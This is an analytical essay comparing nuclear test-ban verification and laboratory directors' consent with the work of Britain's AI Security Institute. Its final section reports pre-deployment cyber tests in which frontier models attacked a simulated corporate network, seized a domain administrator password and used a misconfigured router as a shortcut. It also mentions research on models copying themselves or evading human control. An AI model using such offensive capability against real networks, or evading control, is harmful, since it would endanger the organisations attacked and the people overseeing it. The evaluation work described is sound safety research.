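In January 1988 twenty Americans flew to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and became the first Americans to visit a Soviet test site. A Soviet delegation visited Nevada later that month. Each side explained how it drilled its holes and ran its tests. A drill bit ten feet across impressed the Soviet visitors because they could drill holes only three feet wide.

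The two sides then had to agree on how rock at the test sites carried a shock wave. Each measured samples from the sites and built a model from the results. If the models had differed, they could have calculated two different yields from the same cable record. John Shaner of Los Alamos remembered some apprehension about this in his discussions with Vadim Simonenko, from the Soviet weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70. But when they compared their first results in Nevada in July, Shaner recalled, the results "agreed so well that we were both relieved."

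The Americans exploded their bomb on 17 August 1988 in a test named Kearsarge. Soviet specialists had been working at the site for weeks. Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, sat with the Americans on one side of the control room, and Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team, sat with his colleagues on the other. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, Hecker recalled fearing that the bomb would fail and that the Russians he had invited would have nothing to measure. The bomb worked, and on 14 September the teams repeated the experiment at Semipalatinsk with a Soviet bomb.

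The two sides exchanged their cable data, and according to Eilers the yields agreed well in both cases. The White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX".

Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports of an awkward result for Washington: the American cables in Nevada put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit of 150, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140, as planned. The American ambassador to the talks insisted the true yield was clearly below 150. He may well have been right, since the cable readings were within their stated margin of error. But Washington would probably have put a Soviet test with the same readings on its next list of likely violations. The US government also declined to publish the yield of the Soviet test, so outside seismologists could not use it to check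 their own methods.

### Measuring a bomb without learning its design

The experiment succeeded largely because the people who ran it understood how the bombs were designed. A cable close to a nuclear explosion can pick up more than the shock wave, and an expert could learn something about the weapon's design from the timing of some signals. Only people who knew which details were secret could say which signals to block. After the two tests, specialists from the three American laboratories worked with their Soviet counterparts on devices that would stop the cables from picking up classified information.

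The agreement limited the speed of oscilloscopes because faster ones could record secret details of how a bomb performed. Mikhailov shipped two to Nevada that exceeded the limit. Eilers thought he simply wanted to shake everybody up and show that the Soviet Union had good technology.

Both teams were also acting under orders. The scientists in Geneva had made no progress until their foreign ministers told them to run an experiment, and no laboratory could have admitted foreign weapons designers on its own. Neither government relied on goodwill. Troy Wade, who took part in the negotiations, recalled in the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* that both delegations included intelligence agents and that the visitors caused tension among the site's workers. Once the two governments had agreed, they needed nobody else's consent, unlike AI institutes that want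 to test a closed model together.

The laboratories risked little if verification succeeded, because the treaty let them continue testing up to 150 kilotons and better verification gave them more work. In the 1988 testimony in which he warned against ending tests, Hecker also said that the laboratories' responsibilities, including verification, would grow under almost any arms control scenario. Verifying the threshold treaty was compatible with both positions, unlike a full test ban.

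### The 1990 protocol

The negotiators returned to Geneva to write rules based on the experiment. Paul Robinson, who had run the weapons programme at Los Alamos, led the American delegation, and Mikhailov led the Soviet scientists. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the resulting protocol on 1 June 1990. It lets each side inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, inspectors can also measure the shock wave with cables and use seismic stations inside the testing country.

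These low triggers make cheating harder. Without them, a country hiding a 300-kiloton test in an underground cavity would only have to make it look like 150 kilotons. Under the protocol it has to make the test look like about 35 kilotons, or inspectors will arrive and find the cavity. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) estimated that such a cavity would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and that the United States might still detect the work.

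Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, were among the committee's witnesses. The committee concluded that the United States could verify the limit, but accepted that Soviet tests slightly above 150 kilotons might go undetected. It also ruled out any major past Soviet violation. American experts had by then lowered their estimates of Soviet yields, partly because they had calibrated their seismic methods against on-site measurements. The cables had provided some of the calibration promised in the 1974 treaty.

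The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990 by 98 votes to none, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and the treaty took effect that December. The two sides applied the new procedures to three American tests before testing stopped.

Van der Vink and Paine regarded the whole effort as a detour. Crews have to install the cables before a test, so the cables are useless for finding a secret one, which is the main problem under a full ban. Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who left in 1988, wrote soon afterwards that some people in government saw this as an advantage, because time spent on cables would hold off demands for a full ban. The White House also rejected a congressional proposal for twelve seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from that country. Van der Vink and Paine saw a conflict of interest, because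 the institutions that judged whether Washington could verify a treaty opposed further limits.

Gaffney's account makes this charge hard to dismiss, at least against the officials who set the policy. It is less clear that the detour prevented a full ban, since Reagan and Bush opposed one on other grounds and would probably have kept opposing it even with perfect seismic data. Hecker has said that far larger political changes had made the treaty irrelevant by the time it was ratified. He valued the experiment more for the access it gave to Soviet weapons scientists.

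### Securing Russia's nuclear material

In Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Mikhailov describes the experiment's main result as "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists" rather than the monitoring procedures.

The Soviet scientists were the first to propose further cooperation. Simonenko tried to interest Hecker in joint scientific experiments while they were still in Nevada. In 1990 the Soviet side invited American weapons scientists to its two secret design centres, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16 (now Sarov). Hecker wanted to go, partly to learn about a weapons programme that American intelligence understood poorly. He spent more than a year trying to interest the Department of Energy, whose officials, he thought, had more to fear from a mistake than to gain from a success.

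The collapse of the Soviet Union changed their minds. In December 1991 the energy secretary, James Watkins, asked the laboratory directors how to stop Soviet weapons scientists from taking their skills to countries such as Iran or Iraq. Hecker suggested asking the people who ran the Soviet laboratories. The Russian directors came to the United States in February 1992, and Hecker (2017) recalls landing in Sarov on the 23rd of that month. Mikhailov had obtained permission by asking President Boris Yeltsin directly, and in March he became Russia's minister of atomic energy.

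The laboratories began with basic science, including experiments with very strong magnetic fields. The more urgent problem was the plutonium and enriched uranium stored across Russia, which thieves might sell. A programme between the two governments was making slow progress, and work on a planned storage site stopped in December 1993. Hecker proposed that the laboratories directly help Russian institutes guard their material and keep exact accounts of it. The Department of Energy agreed in March 1994, and Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed a contract in June. By 1996, according to Los Alamos Science, the laboratories' programme had grown from $2 million to $45 million and from one Russian institute to eight.

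The friendships of 1988 deserve only some of the credit for this. At the Los Alamos round table, Joseph Pilat warned his colleagues against interpreting the 1980s in light of later cooperation, since Soviet scientists then still worked within limits set by their government. His colleague Paul White thought that the personal ties had made a quick response possible once the politics changed. The dates fit White's view, since Hecker had his contacts by 1990 but could do almost nothing with them until the president was worried, after which the first visits took only two months to arrange.

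The cooperation lasted for more than twenty years, though it became harder. By 2001 Hecker was complaining that Americans had to give 45 days' notice to enter Sarov. Delegations from both governments met in Nevada in 2013 to mark the experiment's 25th anniversary, but the 30th, in 2018, passed with "official silence on both sides", according to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. Veterans at Chelyabinsk-70 wrote to Hecker that September, hoping that the cooperation would resume. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* reports that tensions between the two countries forced both of Hecker's Russian co-editors to withdraw their names from his English-language history of the cooperation.

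## How the laboratory directors came to accept a full test ban, 1992 to 1999

The threshold treaty allowed the weapons laboratories to keep testing. In 1978 their directors went to Jimmy Carter to argue against a full ban. In the 1990s the US government told the laboratories to stop testing, and the directors at that time accepted the decision. The change took about three years and cost the government several billion dollars a year.

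### Fifteen more tests

The Soviet Union stopped testing before the United States did. Protests in Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk test site, and in October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium. A year later Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which George Bush reluctantly signed. The law suspended American tests for nine months and required them to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then (von Hippel 2019, *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*). In between, the government could carry out up to 15 more tests, three of them with Britain.

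The conditions were strict. A safety test had to try out a specific new safety feature in an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that the test was vital to national security. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was insensitive high explosive for submarine missile warheads, and the Navy had already rejected it because it would make the warheads heavier.

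In the spring of 1993 officials asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. O'Leary, who had no background in nuclear weapons, astonished her staff by saying she wanted to learn more first, and she called a meeting. Two laboratory officials presented the proposals, one of them George Miller, who had co-written Livermore's 1987 report in favour of testing. Ray Kidder, who had written the opposing review, and von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who supported a ban, attended as outsiders and questioned the technical case for the tests.

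Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, argued that the administration had to let the laboratories conduct nuclear tests to win their directors' support for a test ban treaty.

O'Leary was not persuaded. Von Hippel remembers that Al Narath, the director of Sandia, then told her in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if she gave them as much money for not testing as for testing. The secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly disagreed with her, but Bill Clinton took her side and extended the moratorium in July 1993. He said he would prepare to test if another country tested. China did so that October, but the United States did not resume testing.

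At this point the directors had not consented to anything. They had asked for tests and lost.

### How small a test is worth having

Negotiations on a comprehensive treaty began in Geneva in 1994, before the American government had decided whether it should allow very small explosions. In the spring of 1995 the three directors met officials and military commanders at the Omaha headquarters of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war. In an interview from about 2001, Hecker said they called this meeting the "Confidence Conference". The laboratories explained what they could learn from tests of different sizes.

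Hecker said the laboratories could do most of what the existing arsenal needed with tests of one kiloton. Tests of 500 tons would be much less useful, and tests of 100 tons less useful still. The smallest tests under discussion were hydronuclear experiments, which release less nuclear energy than four pounds of high explosive. Los Alamos thought these were very important for safety, but Livermore was less convinced. By Hecker's account, most people at the meeting favoured a limit of a few hundred tons.

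JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on defence, examined the same range of yields that summer. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the history of every weapon type due to stay in the stockpile. Its 14 authors included Richard Garwin, who had written to Carter in 1978 in favour of a ban. They concluded that the country could have high confidence in these weapons, based on more than 1,000 tests. They found that the problems that had once required tests came mainly from incomplete design work, and that designers had since corrected them.

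Their argument about small tests depended on boosting, in which a little fusion gas inside the primary of a modern weapon ignites and greatly increases the yield. A test of about 500 tons is just large enough to show the gas igniting, and designers can then estimate the full yield. But the warheads most in need of such a check would be those that factories rebuilt decades later, with changed materials and methods. A few years of small tests before a ban could improve the computer codes but could not check warheads that did not yet exist. To check those, the tests would have to continue indefinitely, and the ban would become another threshold treaty.

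Drell and his colleagues saw little value in tests too small for boosting, and no persuasive case for hydronuclear experiments. They gave higher priority to widening each weapon's performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield designers expect from the primary and the lowest yield it needs to produce. One way to do this is to replace the boost gas more often.

This undercut the compromise that most people in Omaha had wanted. Conservatives were suspicious of the study. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* complained that Drell had held the opposite view as recently as 1992 and that his reasons for changing it were unclear. Critics of the laboratories also doubted JASON. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship* objected to an earlier JASON review because the Energy Department had asked questions so narrow that every answer was yes. The testing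 study is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it contradicted the Los Alamos laboratory on hydronuclear experiments.

### The question General Shalikashvili asked

In the summer of 1995 General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, invited the three directors to the Pentagon before he advised Clinton. Hecker recalled that the general asked whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not honestly say yes, but immediately added that he could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests.

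Hecker believed that if the directors had said tests were necessary, Shalikashvili would have recommended testing, because he could hardly override the only people in a position to know. They therefore had much the same power as the directors who went to see Carter. But Shalikashvili had asked a narrow question, which they could answer without abandoning their technical views.

James Schlesinger, who had taken the directors to Carter in 1978, later complained that the government had asked the laboratories only how best to sustain confidence in the weapons once testing was over. The U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997) records his testimony that nobody had asked them how to maximise confidence, which would obviously have meant continuing to test.

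In letters to Senator Jon Kyl, a leading opponent of the treaty, Hecker and Bruce Tarter of Livermore both wrote that their laboratories had not fundamentally changed their view of testing. Tarter said the laboratories' job had changed, since they no longer designed new weapons. He still thought it unlikely that he could certify an entirely new weapon without tests.

Hecker also kept his opinion of the treaty's diplomatic benefits out of his advice. He said that many people could tell the president about those benefits, but only three could tell him that they had lost confidence in the weapons.

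### The terms of August 1995

In the first week of August, two senior Energy Department officials, Charles Curtis and Victor Reis, telephoned Hecker to say that Clinton had decided on a ban at "zero yield". Clinton announced it on 11 August. Hecker thought zero yield made no technical sense, because plutonium gives off neutrons even when sitting on a shelf. In practice, the rule allows laser fusion and plutonium experiments that do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Hecker told Kyl that the laboratories "could not live with" a stricter reading.

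Clinton attached safeguards, as Kennedy had in 1963. He promised to support the laboratories, keep the country able to resume testing, and improve intelligence on other countries' tests. Under Safeguard F, the last of these safeguards, the president "would be prepared to withdraw" from the treaty and test if the secretaries of defence and energy, advised by the directors and others, could no longer certify an essential type of weapon. Robert Barker, a Livermore weapons designer who wanted to resume testing, pointed out to the Senate that this was not a promise to test. Hecker expected Safeguard F to be extremely difficult to use, and understood the decision as the end of testing.

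The most expensive promise was the stockpile stewardship programme. Confidence in the weapons rested on the people who had designed and tested them, and those people would eventually retire. The programme was supposed to develop new tools while they were still there to judge whether the tools worked. These tools included much faster computers, X-ray machines that could film a mock weapon imploding, and lasers that could briefly create conditions like those in a nuclear explosion.

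According to von Hippel, each director named the investments his laboratory would need to support a ban. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion building with 192 lasers. Los Alamos got an X-ray facility and Sandia a microsystems complex. By the autumn of 1993 a White House official was making the budget office set aside at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, and the laboratories had great freedom in how to spend it. In 1997 Senator Carl Levin put the stewardship budget at more than $4 billion a year.

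Hecker supported the decision on these terms, but he asked Curtis and Reis not to present him as a proponent of the treaty. "I accept it, but I do not promote it," he said later.

### A yearly question and a rival laboratory

Hecker also worried that in five or ten years a director might lose confidence in a weapon and have to tell the president, unasked, that the country must either withdraw it or test it. That would take a lot of nerve. Hecker credited Shalikashvili with the solution, which was to ask the directors every year. Until then, a director had certified a weapon only once, when it entered the stockpile.

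Miller, who later ran Livermore, has described how the yearly assessment works. The team responsible for a weapon presents its evidence to the director. A team from the other design laboratory reviews the same weapon using its own calculations, and an internal "red team" looks for mistakes. Strategic Command has a separate panel of experts. Reis told the Senate that the panel included former designers, "old bulls" who tended to be more conservative than the laboratories. The three directors and the head of Strategic Command then each tell the president, through the secretaries of energy and defence, whether a nuclear test is necessary.

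The need for another laboratory to review Los Alamos's work helped Livermore survive. With the Cold War over, some people in the Clinton administration thought the country no longer needed two laboratories that could design nuclear weapons. But according to AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995), O'Leary said in September 1995 that the Pentagon "was not comfortable" without a reviewer independent of Los Alamos, a role Livermore would fill. Clinton kept all three laboratories. The Pentagon's reasoning makes sense because a nuclear test could prove a designer wrong, and once testing had ended, the best remaining check was another designer with the same secret data.

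Hecker told Kyl in 1997 that Los Alamos had found several problems since 1992 for which it would once have turned to a test in the kiloton range. Its staff instead used calculations, non-nuclear experiments and old test data, and Livermore reviewed the results. Tarter wrote that on some issues both laboratories had to work independently before they found a solution that each could accept. Review between the laboratories is better at catching technical mistakes than at correcting for a shared interest, because the same programme funds both.

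### The 1999 vote

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 but still needed the approval of a Senate with a Republican majority. Kyl sent the directors 21 questions in 1997. Hecker suspected that Kyl was looking for a sentence to quote against the treaty. Hecker's written answer that confidence in the stockpile had "decreased somewhat" since testing ended could be used that way. Reis, who ran the weapons programme at the Energy Department, said that his own confidence was at least as high as in 1993. Hecker recalled that Kyl was disappointed in him for not taking a stand like Harold Agnew's in 1978, and that people often said Hecker had "sold out".

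Others in the programme were less comfortable with the treaty than the official letters suggested. Senator Thad Cochran said in 1997 that nearly all the senior people his staff had talked to at the laboratories and the Energy Department wanted to delay joining it until stewardship was more mature.

On 7 October 1999, six days before the vote, the three directors testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Paul Robinson, who had negotiated the 1990 protocol to the threshold treaty, now ran Sandia, and John Browne had succeeded Hecker at Los Alamos. The Congressional Record (1999) reproduces part of the exchange, in which Levin pressed each director to say whether he was "on board". Robinson said he would accept stewardship as a substitute for tests. Tarter said the treaty was the senators' job, but he was willing to rely on stewardship if he could count on Safeguard F. Browne said yes,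 provided the government kept up the funding and Safeguard F was in place.

But Robinson (2008) later recalled also telling the committee that testing complete weapons was the preferred method and that giving it up meant having "to live with uncertainty". The next day Senator Jeff Sessions, an opponent of the treaty, quoted a newspaper headline about experts who thought a ban could impair the safety of nuclear arms, and remarked that the directors had "maneuvered around a bit" before agreeing. In a joint statement the same day, the directors said they were confident that a fully supported stewardship programme could maintain the deterrent without tests, although nobody could ever guarantee it.

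The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval required 67 votes. Only four Republicans supported the treaty, according to International Information Programs, a US government news service.

Hecker thought the testimony made the treaty easier to defeat, because people remembered it as three directors refusing their support. The testimony probably did not decide the result. Von Hippel recounts that Kyl had quietly persuaded Republicans to commit in advance to voting against the treaty, and that the Republican leader kept the debate too short for supporters to rally the public. Opponents also doubted that anyone could verify the treaty or that it would stop other countries from getting the bomb. With the treaty 19 votes short, even three enthusiastic directors might not have been enough, and their 1995 deal had never required enthusiasm. Their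 reluctant acceptance was enough for a president who already wanted the treaty, but it also let senators who opposed the treaty quote the directors' reservations.

The directors' assurance about New START in 2010 was far more helpful to Barack Obama. It was also easier to give, because that treaty limited the number of deployed weapons and took nothing away from the laboratories. Funding was better too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the administration had just proposed a 13 per cent budget increase and a ten-year funding plan, and Miller, by then Livermore's director, praised both. Ten former laboratory directors had written to express concern about the administration's preference for refurbishing old warheads over replacing them. Miller called their concern legitimate but the policy workable.

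### Insurance or payment for consent

Narath's remark to O'Leary sounds as if he was stating what he wanted in return for his support, and later events fit that reading. The White House set a minimum budget, each director chose his investments, and in 1999 Browne's support still depended on the money. Von Hippel notes that by 2019 inflation-adjusted spending on the weapons programme was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 per cent. He thinks it would be unfair to blame stewardship for all of this growth, and attributes some of it to wider dysfunction at the agency that runs the programme.

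But the idea of stewardship is older than the offer, and it had supporters who were not offering to accept the ban in return. Kidder asked for a more modest version in 1987. In the autumn of 1992, before O'Leary took office, Hecker told Los Alamos that it had to start preparing to do without tests. Barker, who opposed the ban and had no reason to flatter Hecker, confirmed this to the Senate in 1997. JASON also found that the country needed such a programme whether or not the treaty allowed small tests.

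Miller reports that laboratory scientists in the programme also worked out why calculations of past nuclear tests had seemed to violate the conservation of energy since the 1960s. Weapons designers could not have relied much on codes that contained such an error.

The National Ignition Facility is the hardest part to justify as insurance. In 1997 officials expected to find out by about 2003 whether its lasers could ignite fusion fuel, and Cochran asked whether failure would be grounds for resuming tests. The lasers did not ignite the fuel until December 2022. The directors kept certifying the weapons every year until then, so ignition was clearly not essential to keeping the stockpile reliable in those years. The facility had other uses, including experiments on how materials behave under extreme pressure, and it attracted good scientists.

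The country probably needed some kind of stewardship programme, and the need for the directors' consent probably made it bigger. Nobody seems to have worked out what the programme would have cost if the directors had had no power to block the ban, so the extra cost is unknown.

Once the programme was under way, Hecker came to believe that occasional tests in place of a serious research programme would be worse than no tests at all. He feared that the laboratories would be reduced to routine maintenance and lose the people who could solve difficult problems.

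A government that wanted to limit AI could not simply copy this bargain. The laboratories needed persuading because a test ban took away their most important tool. A cap on training frontier models would take very little away from an AI institute, and the companies would bear the loss.

### The testing debate since 2025

Some doubts about stewardship persisted at the laboratories. In 2015 Craig Leasure, the acting head of the Los Alamos weapons programme, asked in a laboratory magazine how long allies and adversaries would continue to trust the weapons on the basis of "indirect evidence". Kimball, Blechman and colleagues (2015), in *Letter on National Lab's Recommendation to Resume Nuclear Weapons Testing*, called this a virtual plea for new tests and asked the White House to respond.

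Ten years later, in the autumn of 2025, the pressure came from President Donald Trump, who ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Energy Department does, all the time, using methods that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

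The 1992 law would probably not stop a president who wanted to resume testing. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* still forbids U.S. underground tests after September 1996, but only until a foreign state conducts a test. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times since. On a plain reading, the prohibition ended long ago, leaving only a policy that any president can change. The yearly assessment therefore matters more than it would if the Senate had approved the treaty.

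In March 1992, Miller told a House panel that it would be "imprudent" to accept further limits. He now opposes new tests on both technical and financial grounds. Repeating the 1985 testing programme would cost about $1.65 billion a year in today's dollars, about half of the $3.28 billion budget for all nuclear weapons research, testing and engineering. He expects new tests would wreck stewardship.

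Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, and thinks a few demonstration tests could make it worse because they would probably succeed. He recommends a thorough outside review with access to the secret data. The last such review was in 1999, and its panel included Agnew and Schlesinger.

Hecker argues against new American tests because they would free China to test too and catch up. In his interview of about 2001, he said that the main effect of the test ban treaty had been to freeze the Chinese weapons programme. Russia already had everything it needed, he said, but China had far fewer weapons and less advanced designs. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that experts were making a similar argument that year.

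Some American officials now believe that China is testing in secret. NNSA (2026) announced that on 30 September 2026 the US government set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated a nuclear test muffled by a large cavity, a concealment method that American scientists had begun arguing about in the late 1950s. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, like those American and Soviet scientists made in 1988.

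## Britain's AI Security Institute and its access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has to ask for access to most of what it tests, usually from companies in another country, whereas Los Alamos never had to ask for access to warheads. In other respects, AISI is probably the strongest of the AI institutes. Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Its record therefore gives a good idea of how much an institute can do without owning what it studies.

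The British government set up the institute in 2023, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name to stress national security and criminal misuse. The change to its work was smaller. That year the science secretary, who heads the institute's parent department, DSIT, warned Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute still lists research on whether models could copy themselves or evade human control, alongside its work on cyberattacks.

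### Staff, pay and computing

DSIT (2026) told Parliament in its July annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, and grown to over 100 technical staff. In a June advert for a new director, AISI put its total staff at about 200. In 1999 Los Alamos and Sandia each employed at least 35 times as many people.

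The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government allocated it £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*. EconoTimes does not specify the period this sum covers, but it equals a little less than two years of the existing budget.

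Hiring was an early difficulty. Leading AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week, but the civil service normally has to hold a fair and open competition for every post. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, describes its solution in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Under "Class Approvals", the institute can appoint a small number of specialists without open competition if it keeps to agreed limits on the type of role and gives candidates technical and behavioural interviews.

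The institute also uses an allowance to get around civil service pay limits. In AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for specialists in controlling AI agents, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" makes up the rest. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that this is still less than the private sector pays.

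The drawback of hiring by exception is that the appointments are for fixed periods. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a 24-month appointment for the institute's head of testing, notified in April 2025. The people who could contradict the laboratories' directors in 1978 had spent decades in the weapons programme, and two-year posts are unlikely to produce many people with that experience.

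Long service may matter less in AI, though. Two years covers several generations of models, and someone who has just left a frontier company may know more about how it trains them than an official with twenty years in government. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But experience gained at the companies goes out of date quickly, and the people who have it may want to go back.

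On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Jade Leung, who had helped establish the institute, would step back from her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She remained at the institute as vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

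### How a pre-deployment test works

For example, the institute had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to test from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model within about a week.

OpenAI supplied the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. With them on, a failed attack might only mean that the model had refused to try. Safeguards can also fail, and anyone who stole the weights could remove them, so a government needs to know what the model can do without them.

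The institute then tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an attacker can break into without harming anyone. A typical attempt took more than 15 hours. Twelve attempts in a row would have taken about a week, so the institute must have run several at once to fit them into four days. The range had taken five months to build, so it had to be ready before the model arrived.

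The institute shares its test results with the company and, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, with national security partners and foreign counterparts. The public did not learn the results until 1 December, when the model was already on sale.

The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI had defined that level, decided that the model met it and chosen to launch, so the institute was checking the company's judgement against the company's own standard. This is useful, but the president asked the laboratory directors a different kind of question each year, which was whether the country needed to test its nuclear weapons.

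### Zero Energy

The range is called Zero Energy, and the institute considers it the hardest it has built. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network and contained a route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

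Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate Windows domains, for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on each machine and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture.

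The model started on a machine connected to the network, but with no network account. Its task was to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator, which would give it control of the domain's Windows systems. The institute told it only the objective.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
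| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and "built or repaired their own tools". The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

The institute's staff cautioned that the test differed from an attack on a real company. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, whereas a real company might have had people watching for intruders. The institute had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in a simulation, and it had not installed security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. However, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have made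 the attacks more effective.

The institute had misconfigured a router on the range, so a model could make its connections look as if they came from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the range easier than intended, and the result is weaker evidence about how models would perform against a perfectly configured network, though real networks contain mistakes too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the jump between the older model and the newer ones is hard to explain by the router alone.

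Few governments have this expertise. A general computer scientist could not have built the range, and the list of caveats is what one would hope for from a body whose advice might support a treaty. The test is also cheap to repeat, since at the median cost all twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 in model usage.

The result also reveals a weakness in the institute's forecasting. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A body that advises on limits has to judge how quickly abilities will arrive, and the people who knew this test best expected them to arrive later than they did. The institute now needs a harder range, because when two models both succeed every time, testers can compare them only by speed.

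Cheap tests can also mislead. In July 2026 the institute warned that estimates of a model's cyber abilities depend on how much computing power testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If two countries agreed to limit models above some level of cyber ability, they would also have to agree on a testing budget, because the same model might pass at one budget and fail at another.

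### How long a lead lasts

The institute has also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, which would matter directly in negotiations. It estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, based on how much earlier closed models with similar results on cyber tests had come out. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open models have been catching up.

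This helps with the first job of a technical authority, which is to tell leaders what a limit would stop. If the United States and Britain restricted their own companies' most capable models but left open models alone, the restriction would keep a given cyber ability out of general circulation for perhaps half a year, assuming the gap between closed and open models stayed the same. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so an open model with its abilities might then appear between about March and June 2027. Anyone who downloaded that model could remove its safeguards, so the fact that the institute tested with safeguards off would no longer be much reassurance.

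This projection is rough because the institute measured the gap using other models and before Zero Energy. The gap could also depend partly on closed models, since developers of open models can learn from them, for example by training on their answers. A limit on closed models might therefore slow open ones too.

Both open models come from Chinese companies, so the measurement partly answers another of the laboratories' old questions, how far along the other side is. The answer is partial because a Chinese company could have better models that it has not published. Hecker had the same difficulty in 1988 with Soviet weapons that might be under secret development.

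The work's great advantage for an institute in Britain's position is that it requires nothing from a company before it launches a model. Testers can download open models and buy access to closed ones, although safeguards may hide some of the closed models' capabilities.

### The White House request

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

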